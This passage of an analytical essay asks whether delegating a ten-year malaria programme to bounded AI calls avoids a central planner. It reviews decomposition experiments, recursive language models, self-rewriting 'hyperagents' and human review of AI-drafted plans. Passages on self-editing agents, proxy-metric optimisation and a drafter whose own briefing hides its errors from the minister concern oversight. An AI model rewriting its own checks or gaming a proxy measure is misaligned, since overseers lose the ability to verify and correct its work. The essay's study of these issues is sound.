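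Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Thorstad thinks it may be rational to trust quick thinking, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. Even then, he thinks, the answer itself may be irrational. He adds that on many views people face only the first few levels, since they can't respond to considerations any higher up. At the twelfth level, the rational thing may be to do nothing.

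This is probably the most useful answer for the ministry, because it lets the series of planners stop for ordinary reasons of time and money. But the ministry might be right to spend no time deciding how to split the drafting and still end up with a bad split.

### What each level costs

An endless series can have a small total cost, and a short one can be ruinous. Suppose that carrying out the tasks takes W hours, and that each level of planning takes r times as long as the level below it. If r is less than 1, the total over all levels is

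$$W(1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots) = \frac{W}{1-r}.$$

For 100 hours of execution, the totals are:

| Work at each level, relative to the level below | Total with six levels of planning | Total if the levels never end |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 111 hours | 111 hours |
| one half | 198 hours | 200 hours |
| nine tenths | 522 hours | 1,000 hours |
| the same | 700 hours | no limit |
| twice as much | 12,700 hours | no limit |

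With a ratio of one tenth, the first level of planning takes ten hours, the second takes one hour, the third takes six minutes, and the fourth takes 36 seconds. Although the total is low, an endless series could never begin, because Premise 3 puts each plan before the one below it and there would be no first plan. The planner at the tenth level would also have to finish in 36 microseconds. The ministry still needs a base case, but at this ratio it can stop after three or four levels and hardly notice the difference.

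It is hard to say which ratio is realistic. If deciding how long to think is harder than the original decision, the ratio might be above 1. But that claim seems to be about getting the answer right, and a ministry can allow an hour for choosing a split and accept the result. This may create more work later than it saves. For example, if nobody tells the costing AI that the trial could change which drugs the island buys, it may have to do its work twice.

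### Three consultations, six levels

In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano objected that genies would demand an impractical amount of human effort. He thought it would be especially bad if humans needed advice from AI systems to make their decisions, and those systems needed humans to make decisions for them. Human effort might then grow exponentially with the number of levels, which would be worse than, say, a hundredfold increase.

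Suppose the minister has to decide whether to change insecticides. She consults three AIs, about cost, about resistance, and about whether villagers will let the sprayers in. The costing AI needs a ruling from her on whether to count the hours of nurses borrowed from the maternity wards. Before she can give one, she consults three more AIs, and each of those needs a ruling as well. If every decision requires three consultations, and every consultation raises one further decision, the sixth level alone contains

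$$3^6 = 729$$

consultations. Adding the levels above it and the original decision gives 1,093 items. At ten minutes each, they would take 182 hours of the minister's time, or more than four working weeks, for one decision about insecticide.

Christiano gave no numbers, and this example assumes that every consultation takes as long as the decision it serves. If each took a tenth as long, a decision's three consultations would together take three tenths of its time, and the whole tree, however deep, would add less than five minutes to the minister's first ten. In general, if each decision needs b consultations and each takes a fraction s of the decision's time, the ratio r in the earlier formula is b times s. The total has a limit only if r is less than 1, so three consultations that each take a third of the decision's time are already too many. The ministry could also save effort by reusing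 answers, since many of the 729 questions would probably be about the same mosquito survey.

Christiano's remedy was to have the AI predict most of the person's answers and call her only occasionally. If it called her about one item in a hundred, the minister would deal with about eleven items instead of 1,093. Yudkowsky doubted that such predictions would be reliable at the most critical moments. He imagined something important that a person would say at least once in a hundred rounds of commands. In any one round, the reasonable prediction is that she won't say it. If the AI makes that prediction in all hundred rounds, it will miss what she would have said, and the result could be catastrophic.

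### Looking for the planner among the parts

The ministry doesn't need an endless series of planners. The series can stop when someone divides the work competently without a plan for doing so, or when the pieces are small enough to do directly. Checking the people or AIs that judge the plans raises a similar worry, which also depends on whether each check needs another before it. But even if the series is finite, something on the island may still be planning.

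None of the AIs that answer the 42 questions weighs what the programme will do over ten years, and the clerk only follows a rule. If the trial design changes so that it needs the results of the mosquito survey, one answer changes from no to yes, and the clerk, following the rule, moves the survey ahead of the trial. The clerk doesn't know why the order changed, and the AI that gave the new answer never saw the order. The whole arrangement, including the person who chose the questions and the rule, may be what selects the tasks and their order in light of their expected joint effect.

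Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford fits this case, though he used it to make a point about minds and bodies. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and administrative offices, and then asks where the University is. He expects another building, but the University is just the way everything he has seen fits together. An inspector who examined the ministry's AIs one at a time and reported that none of them was a planner could be making the same mistake. Each AI might have a narrow subject and an hour to finish, while the arrangement of AIs covers all their subjects and runs for the full ten years.

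## What happens when bounded AI calls write the decomposition?

In late 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built an arrangement like this from more than a million tiny jobs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks take at least 1,048,575.

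Earlier tests had asked models to write out the whole solution in one go. The models usually managed five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Even a low error rate is enough to cause this. A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 moves without a mistake, and no realistic chance of making a million.

### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call (a fresh request to the model) for each move. The prompt (the text the model receives) contained the rules, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return one move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt.

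Several calls answered each prompt independently, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. To estimate how well this works, suppose that a call is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is about 99.9 per cent. With k at 2, that chance would be about 35 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if p is below one half, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

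The small size of the calls also matters, because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. The paper's formula implies that, at the same error rate, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would make solving the puzzle more than 10,000 times as expensive.

The system also discarded answers as suspect if they were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, but beyond roughly 700 tokens the rate rose to about one in ten. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake and then repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the length limit.

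With k at 3 and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model read a list backwards and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but calls to the same model can make the same error. If all the ministry's AIs misread the same column of the clinic records, a vote among them will confirm the mistake.

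### The two-line plan in every prompt

None of these calls had to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt contained a rule for choosing the move. Under the rule, a call moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it in place.

With two disks, the rule moves the small disk to the second peg, the large disk to the third, and then the small disk on top of the large one. The rule's two lines are the whole plan for all million moves, and following them never requires looking ahead.

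Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the strategy at the start, because they wanted to test execution separately from what they call insights, which include coming up with plans and strategies. They also assumed that somebody had already decided what counts as one step. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that this assumption is unrealistic for most work, where the boundaries between steps are irregular and someone has to infer them.

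The calls did little planning, as a small change to the puzzle shows. The rule works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the calls could follow it perfectly for 2,097,151 moves and still move the stack to the second peg instead of the third. A call might conceivably notice, since the prompt mentions the third peg, but its instructions are to follow the procedure. By the test of adaptation from *Discovering Agents*, the planner is whoever chose the rule to suit the number of disks.

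An AI could have written that strategy. According to the paper, models asked to solve the puzzle without being given a strategy most often suggest this one. But then a single call would have supplied the whole plan, and the other million would still have been executing it. The plan is also unusually short because the same two-line rule applies to every position in the puzzle, whereas the ministry has no such rule for malaria.

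### Letting the calls do the splitting

An appendix to the same paper goes further and has AI calls write the decomposition. The researchers tried this on multiplying large numbers, which language models find hard to do in one go. Their procedure, Algorithm 4, begins by setting the number of candidates for each decision to 2k − 1, so if a winner needs three votes there are five candidates. It then handles a problem as follows:

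1. It checks how many splits lie above this problem. If the number exceeds a fixed limit, the system stops splitting. Several calls answer the problem directly, other calls vote on the answers, and the winner goes back up.
2. Otherwise, several calls each propose a way to split the problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results. Other calls vote until one proposal has k votes. If none gets that far, the proposal with the most votes wins.
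3. If the winning proposal leaves either of the two problems or the combining rule blank, the system takes the problem to be indivisible and answers it directly, as in the first step.
4. If nothing is blank, the system runs this whole procedure on each of the two smaller problems and adds one to the count of splits.
5. Several calls combine the two results according to the rule, other calls vote on the combined answers, and the winner goes up to the level above.

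For 47,382 × 61,905, a call might propose calculating 47,000 × 61,905 and 382 × 61,905 and adding the results. The first part is 2,909,535,000 and the second is 23,647,710, so the answer is 2,933,182,710. Either part might be split again. The second, for example, could become 300 × 61,905 and 82 × 61,905.

With the limit set at five and enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95 per cent of those with six digits. The experiments, which Meyerson and colleagues call preliminary, show that AI calls can choose the pieces as well as work on them, without anyone writing a separate plan for each split.

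The splitting could end in two ways. A call could leave part of its proposal blank, which gave the model some say over the base case, or the splitting could reach a depth limit. If the count starts at zero, a limit of five allows at most 63 splits and 64 direct answers, however badly the model chooses. The limit is needed because nothing in the procedure checks that the new problems are simpler. A call could propose to split 47,382 × 61,905 into itself and 0 × 61,905, and without the limit that could go on forever. People wrote the limit and the loop that applies it, and they decided that every split would have exactly two parts.

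The model contributed a good deal of its own knowledge. Schoolbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, and a model trained on a large share of the world's text has presumably seen the method many times. It had to recognise a method that fitted and apply it, but it didn't have to discover one. Discovering a method is roughly what the ministry would need someone to do for its malaria programme.

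Multiplication also splits into unusually independent parts. Someone can calculate 382 × 61,905 without knowing anything about 47,000 × 61,905. But if the ministry split its programme into a northern and a southern half, the two would compete for the same nurses and drugs, and mosquitoes might spread resistance from one to the other. Algorithm 4 solves each half without using information about the other, so only the combining step could catch a conflict, and by then both halves are finished.

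Each call that proposed a split acted as a planner. It saw the entire problem at its level and chose two parts for what they would achieve together. Voting produced more proposals, but a single call still made each one. In terms of the previous section's argument, the experiment drops both the premise that every split needs an earlier plan and the policy of never giving a whole piece of planning to one planner. The first call received the whole multiplication problem, but it was still bounded because a person can take in such a problem at a glance.

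### When each question splits itself

Christiano had described a human version years earlier, in a 2016 blog post called *Humans Consulting HCH*, which is also what HCH stands for. A person who receives a question may ask copies of himself smaller questions, and each copy may do the same. Nobody designs the tree of questions in advance, because each person splits only the question he receives. In the ideal version the tree can be any size, but a real one needs a budget.

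Dennett's agents become simpler towards the bottom. In HCH, the questions become simpler but the people answering them remain equally capable, although those at the bottom may know much less about the situation. For example, a copy of the minister who is asked only whether the north has enough sprayers can't point out that the north should not be spraying at all.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested ideas like this under the name factored cognition. It wanted to know when a group can solve a hard problem if each member sees only a small part. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers prepared short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The participants caught some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought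 called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. People who had the whole review, not the participants, had divided the arguments into steps.

Ought later moved from people to language models, but people still did much of the splitting. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert et al., 2023) describes how developers can look for the step where a chain of model calls goes wrong, then break up or rewrite that step by hand. Accuracy in describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent. These gains came from a person who could see the whole chain and knew roughly what a good answer looked like.

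A newer design leaves the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model, which is at first given little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes a program to search the text, divide it and call a model on the pieces. If the ministry supplied twenty years of clinic notes, the program might send each month's notes to a separate call and then add up the cases. A loop of a few lines can launch thousands of calls, and the model can revise the loop after getting results.

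People limit how many levels of splitting are allowed. At the default limit of one, the calls that work on the pieces can't split them further. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, 58 with one level of splitting and 76 with three. More levels don't always help. Qwen3-Coder fell from 48 to 32 on a related test when the limit rose from one to three, which the researchers blame on programming errors that spread into the lower calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the main experiments with two other models, also reports redundant calls and sharply higher costs, apparently from deeper splitting.

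Zhang and colleagues also tried the design on problems made of many interdependent parts. In one version they added hints about how to split such problems. These are the percentages that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved:

| Type of problem | Without splitting | Model splits unaided | Model splits with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
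| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the model did very well without hints. In mathematics and computer science, splitting without hints was far worse than not splitting at all, but splitting with hints was better than not splitting. It seems that a model can solve the pieces of a problem even when it can't work out how to divide the problem into them. In a separate test, the first attempt at a split mattered a good deal for the final score, although the model often recovered from a bad one.

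In this design, the model at the top does the planning, with some guidance. Researchers have also started to train models to plan this way. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call can either solve its problem or make another call, and it returns only its answer to the call above. The base case then depends partly on what the model has learned about when to stop.

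### Orchestrators and the people who brief them

Developers didn't always trust models to write the decomposition. In *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, Sypherd and Belle (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that language models were poor planners. They advised developers to write the plan by hand when the task stays the same.

Six months later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a commercial product in which a model does the planning. This model, the lead agent, takes a user's question, works out a strategy and saves it in case the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. It then briefs several other agents, which search for information at the same time. When they report back, it decides whether to send out more. In this report's terms, the lead agent is an orchestrator. It is also the planner, because it chooses the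 searches with the whole question in view and changes them in response to the results.

Anthropic's developers had to teach the lead agent how to delegate. Early versions launched 50 agents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one agent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers therefore wrote rules into the prompt. Each brief must state an objective, the form of the answer, the tools to use and the limits of the task. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison perhaps two to four agents, and complex research more than ten.

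On an internal test, the system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent. Good planning doesn't account for all of this gain. Anthropic reports that systems of this type use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that on another test, of hard searches, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The company also thought the design unsuitable for work whose parts depend heavily on one another. A malaria programme has many such dependencies. At the time, the lead agent couldn't redirect the others while they were searching, and they couldn't consult each other.

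*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ministry's idea of bounded tasks. It turns an everyday request, such as preparing a report from several files, into an ordered list of at most six subtasks. After the last subtask, a model compares the finished product with the original request and adds anything missing. The researchers include this check because a system can complete every subtask and still fail to do what the user asked.

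On 104 tasks, they separately measured the effects of splitting up the request and of checking back against the whole request. The system scored 0.771 out of 1 with neither, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. These differences are modest, and using both took nearly twice as long as using neither. On twelve of the tasks, the system scored higher with neither than with both.

A system must first decide whether a job needs splitting. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that scores a request from 0 to 10 according to its length, the number of separate requirements, the fields and tools it seems to involve, and words such as "list" or "design". Requests below a threshold go to one agent, and the system splits the rest. The formula is predictable and takes little compute, but it measures the wording of the request. "Eliminate malaria from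 this island within ten years" is eight words long and lists no requirements, so it would probably count as easy.

### Planners that rewrite themselves

In the systems so far, people wrote the loop, the limits or the advice about delegating. They could hand that work to an AI too, but this would bring back the planning regress in a practical form. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Hyperagents*, where they discuss AI systems that improve other AI systems. Such systems usually have one part that does the task and another, the meta agent, that improves the first. The meta agent's design limits how far the improvement can go. Adding another agent to improve the meta agent only moves the limit up a level, and they write that this "ultimately leads to an infinite regress of meta-levels".

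They solve this by putting both parts into a single program that can edit all of its own code. The meta agent can then rewrite both the part that does the task and the instructions it will follow for its next rewrite. A third level is unnecessary because the second can work on itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, contrasts this with earlier self-improving agents, which relied on fixed algorithms written by researchers.

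A run starts from one simple program built around a language model. The system picks a program from its archive, favouring those that have scored well, and lets it produce a modified version of itself. It then tests the new version and adds it to the archive. After 100 rounds, the best programs correctly predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper 71 per cent of the time, while a typical run in which the meta agent couldn't change itself still scored zero. The starting program also scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format. On a second task, designing the rewards that train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 when the meta agent stayed fixed. Versions that people had adapted to these tasks by hand did slightly worse than the self-rewriting ones, though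 the difference could be due to chance.

The meta agents also seem to have become better at improving things in general. The researchers moved some of them to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from changing themselves. In 50 rounds they typically raised the score from zero to about 0.63, while the original meta agent typically failed to raise it. Transferring only the part that had done the earlier tasks helped much less.

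Some of what the programs wrote for themselves looks a lot like planning. One began to keep notes from round to round, recording that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should be to combine the two. It later noted that a change had gone too far, so that it was now accepting 94 per cent of papers, and set a target for the next attempt. Nobody had told it to compare versions in this way. It was choosing its next piece of work by the expected effect on a long series of others.

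So this series of planners ends in a planner that works on itself. The sense in which that planner is bounded is less clear. Each round is a limited job, and the researchers fix the number of rounds. But the meta agent has access to the whole archive, and it may make a change that helps only many generations later.

In the main experiments, the researchers didn't let the programs change the tasks, the way the system chose which version to build on, or the tests that scored the programs. They kept the last two fixed partly for safety. They also did some early work on letting the programs change how versions are chosen, and they think more work on this is promising.

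The arrangement depends on automatic scoring, since a program can try a hundred versions of itself only if each gets a score fairly quickly. The ministry would not know the real score of a ten-year malaria plan for ten years. It would need an earlier measure of success, such as the number of cases next season, and a planner that rewrote itself to improve that number might succeed while the programme as a whole went wrong. Somebody would have to choose the measure and notice when it stopped being a good guide to the programme's success.

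## Can the regress end in human judgment?

The health minister is the obvious person to choose that measure and to notice when it fails. She can think without anyone first writing her a plan, much as a chef can cook without first reciting the recipe. If she decides what the island will do, the series of planners stops with her.

But "the minister decides" could mean several things. She might write the plan herself and leave only the tasks to the AIs. She might choose from several plans an AI has written. Or she might read a single draft and approve it or send it back.

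### What the minister has to know

To write the plan, she must know how the tasks depend on one another, because nobody else will notice that ferry screening wastes money in the second year. She can still ask AIs for facts and forecasts, as Christiano expected people to do, but she has to judge whether she has asked about the right things and whether to believe the answers. At least she doesn't have to look for the flaw in somebody else's ten-year programme. The main drawback is the labour, which is why the ministry wanted an AI to draft the plan.

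Choosing from a menu takes less time. Suppose an AI offers four plans with a forecast for each. If the forecasts are reliable, the minister can choose among the plans knowing only how much she cares about lives, money and the other health programmes, and she may be better placed to decide that than any epidemiologist. If they aren't, she has to judge the forecasts too. Even with reliable forecasts, the menu may omit a good option. If all four plans rely on spraying houses and she has never heard of killing mosquito larvae in ponds, she won't notice that it's missing. To notice such gaps, she needs some of the knowledge she would need to write a plan.

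If she sees only one draft, she needs something else to compare it with, such as last year's programme or a neighbouring island's. A drafter that knows the least she will accept can offer her just that, as in Romer and Rosenthal's budget model. Approving a draft takes the least time of these jobs but may be the hardest to do well, because she has to find the omissions without any hint of where to look.

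A real ministry would probably combine these approaches. The minister might write the first page, which sets out what the programme is for and which budgets it may not touch. She could then choose among options for the most expensive parts and sign the rest.

### Drexler's case for leaving strategy with people

Drexler thinks that leaders can keep strategic decisions because they have time to choose among the good options an AI offers. He adds that adopting a long-term strategy doesn't commit a leader to it for the long term, because people normally revise strategies as circumstances change. Some events might call for an entirely new strategy faster than people can think, but he expects these to be rare, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. People can also approve a strategy that allows for great flexibility in an emergency.

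Drexler also argues that the risks grow and the benefits shrink as leaders hand over higher-level decisions, unless they are very confident that an AI will choose as they would want. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them.

This seems right as a forecast about ministers, but the regress depends on whether they can make the decision well, and keeping the power to decide doesn't guarantee that. The flexibility Drexler recommends also has a drawback. Suppose the minister approves a clause under which the ministry will change insecticides, without asking her, wherever mosquitoes survive the current one. This could save a month of waiting. But thirty such clauses, each of which may or may not come into force, would allow about a billion versions of the programme, and the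 minister would have authorised all of them after thinking about very few.

Drexler expects leaders to need help. In a case study of biomedical research, he suggests that AI systems could describe research proposals in terms of their likely consequences for people, so that humans could oversee complicated plans. Models that predict people's concerns could direct scarce human attention to the parts that need it. For engineering design, he also proposes systems that ask people what they want, explain the options, and report how a proposal might fail. These tools would help a minister with six pages to read on a Friday, but most of what she knew about the plan would come from them.

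### When the drafter also writes the briefing

A minister signs a plan because of what she believes it will do. If that belief came from the AI that wrote the plan, she is checking the AI's work against the AI's own prediction. This can be called the dependence problem. Suppose the AI assumes that the island's mosquitoes bite indoors at night, but in the north they bite outdoors at dusk. The plan will then include too many bed nets, and the AI's forecast will show the nets working well. Because the plan and the forecast agree, the minister won't find the error by comparing them, however carefully she reads.

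A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, c the chance that she rejects a bad draft, and f the chance that she rejects a good one. The share of bad plans among those that she approves is

$$\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose one draft plan in five is bad, and the person approving them rejects 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. About 5 per cent of the plans she approves are then bad. But if her whole briefing comes from a drafter that is sincerely mistaken, the bad drafts may look just like the good ones. In that case she rejects 10 per cent of each, and one approved plan in five is bad, the same as if she had approved everything. If half the bad drafts have faults she can see for herself, such as a budget that doesn't add up, and she still rejects 80 per cent of those, about 13 per cent of the approved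 plans are bad.

She can reduce her dependence by having people check the draft's claims in the villages. Suppose that, according to the draft, 85 per cent of villagers will take the preventive drugs, but when a nurse asks fifty of them, only thirty say they will. If the draft were right, about forty-two or forty-three should have agreed, and a result as low as thirty would be extremely unlikely. This check takes an afternoon and doesn't involve the drafter. But nobody can check in an afternoon whether nets, spraying and drugs together will bring cases down to zero in the ninth year, and a longer plan relies on more claims of that kind.

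Ministers already depend on civil servants who write both the plan and the briefing. But today's minister can usually find someone else who has written such a plan, perhaps a retired official or a doctor who disagrees with the ministry. After ten years of approving AI drafts, the island might have nobody left who had written a plan, and so no human planner to turn to if the minister began to doubt the drafts.

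### Supervising the plan and its execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) put people in roughly the minister's position, though with much less at stake. Its 248 participants worked with a language model on six everyday tasks, such as planning an itinerary or making a credit card payment. The model wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The study examined how people's involvement in each stage affected the results and their trust in the AI.

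There was some reason to expect that people would help. Earlier research had found that language models were poor at producing workable plans alone but useful for supplying drafts to a sound planner, and He and colleagues thought a person might be that planner. Seeing the whole plan before the AI acted might also help people better understand what it was going to do.

Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution. But it didn't bring their trust into line with whether the outcome was correct. The researchers think this may be because the model's plans were plausible even when they were wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people's changes made the plan worse.

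These tasks are very different from planning a malaria programme. Most adults know roughly what a sensible itinerary looks like, and the simulation ended soon enough for mistakes to show. A minister has neither advantage, so she might rely even more on whether a plan sounds right. But she does have staff and several weeks, which the participants lacked. Newer models presumably write better plans too, though this could make the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

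He and colleagues also draw on earlier work in which well-placed trust alone did not improve people's decisions. For a person and an AI to do better together, they need complementary strengths, and the person must know when to override the machine. The minister may know that two northern villages have refused to deal with the health service since a botched vaccination campaign. If this isn't in the clinic records, the drafter can't account for it, and her review might be very valuable.

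### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Experts can also misjudge a proposal on paper. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas. Other experts had written some of the ideas, and a language model had written the rest. The researchers then compared reviewers' scores for the same ideas before and after someone had carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects develop, reports the average changes:

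| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before people tried the ideas, the AI's scored higher on effectiveness than the experts', 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the AI's scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared idea by idea. So the experiment shows that the AI's ideas lost their lead when people tried them, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the experts'.

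Reviewers who see only an idea must guess how the experiments will turn out, while reviewers of finished projects have the results and tend to expect more rigour. Three of the four scores for experts' ideas hardly changed, even though these differences might have lowered everyone's scores.

Part of the explanation may be selection. In an earlier study by the same group, the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the best-looking idea from a large pile favours ideas whose faults don't show. Suppose a reviewer's score is an idea's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. If q is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the errors, then on average

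$$\text{real lead} = \frac{q^2}{q^2+e^2} \times \text{apparent lead}.$$

When the errors vary as much as true quality, half of an idea's apparent lead over the average idea is due to error, and the share rises to four fifths when the errors vary twice as much. The same would apply to a minister who picks the most impressive plan from a menu, even if the drafter is honest.

A research idea resembles a plan more than a flight booking does, because someone has to work on it for a while before anyone can tell whether it was good. But each of these projects was small enough for a researcher to finish within the study. The ministry can't assign ten plans at random to ten islands and compare them ten years later. It could try part of a plan in two districts for one season, which would test the spraying and perhaps how well it works with nets. The minister would learn little from that trial about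 whether the ferry screening should begin in year six or year eight.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test of foresight. The task is to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of standard tests. Both ideas have the same aim, such as getting round a language model's safety training. The researchers compared 25 human experts with an AI system that combined a tool for finding papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 they had trained for the task.

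On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The AI system was right 64.4 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent on the full set of questions. Its advantage apparently came from the special training, since leading models without it, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the search tool.

Suppose the minister compares four plans in a knockout tournament, so the best plan has to win two comparisons. If she judges each comparison as well as those experts did, she chooses the best plan 24 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for a random choice. At 64.4 per cent accuracy she chooses it 41 per cent of the time, and at 77 per cent, 59 per cent of the time. The earlier calculation counted her choice from four plans as two bits of optimisation, but that holds only if she picks the best plan. If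 she can't tell the plans apart, she contributes no optimisation by discarding three of them.

Experts may be bad at ranking two respectable plans and still be very good at rejecting a hopeless one. An epidemiologist who can't tell whether plan A will save more lives than plan B might notice at once that both wrongly schedule spraying before the survey. In that case, people would do better at vetoing bad drafts than at choosing the best of several. The test also doesn't measure values, and no forecasting score can settle whether the island should take money from childhood vaccination.

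Training a better forecaster requires a record of what worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small language models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which record how well each idea performed. AI research produces many such results. But few islands have eliminated malaria, and they did it in different decades with different mosquitoes and budgets, so an AI would have much less to learn from, as do the minister's own experts.

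Models may also be getting better at choosing what to do next without leaderboards of this kind. According to gentic.news, an AI news site, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models with people in research sessions. The best model's proposed next step beat the human's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's did so 64 per cent of the time by April 2026. These are single steps, and someone had already decided what the research was about. According to the same account, people are better, for now, at deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach has reached a dead end.

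### Where planning ends at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that build these models have a version of the island's arrangement, in which AI agents carry out research tasks and people decide what the research is for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

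Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes still needed at least one human intervention. But by mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation, so someone who did nothing but supervise would have about nineteen minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is consistent with people doing the planning, but it isn't strong evidence, because plans are short. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the two-line rule determined every move but was a tiny fraction of all the text that the million calls produced. A researcher who asks an agent which of six experiments to run first may spend a month following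 a one-paragraph answer.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research its model Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which also comes from Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI works without anyone in the loop. At AL3, an AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

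At AL4 a person still writes the prompt and Claude plans within the task, so the 26 per cent is not a share of strategic decisions. The choice of tasks would pass to the AI at AL5, where it could identify a problem, work out what needed doing, test a solution and put it into use. But a "high-level prompt" can be narrow, such as "Draw up a spraying schedule for this district", or very broad, such as "Eliminate malaria from this island within ten years". The figure would count both as work that the AI leads, though the second leaves nearly all the planning to the AI.

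Anthropic's own models also made the ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If the rater tends to mistake light supervision for close direction, or the reverse, the published figure will reflect that error. Anyone at Anthropic who relies on the index to judge how much people still control would then have a small dependence problem too, because the model's error could affect their judgment.

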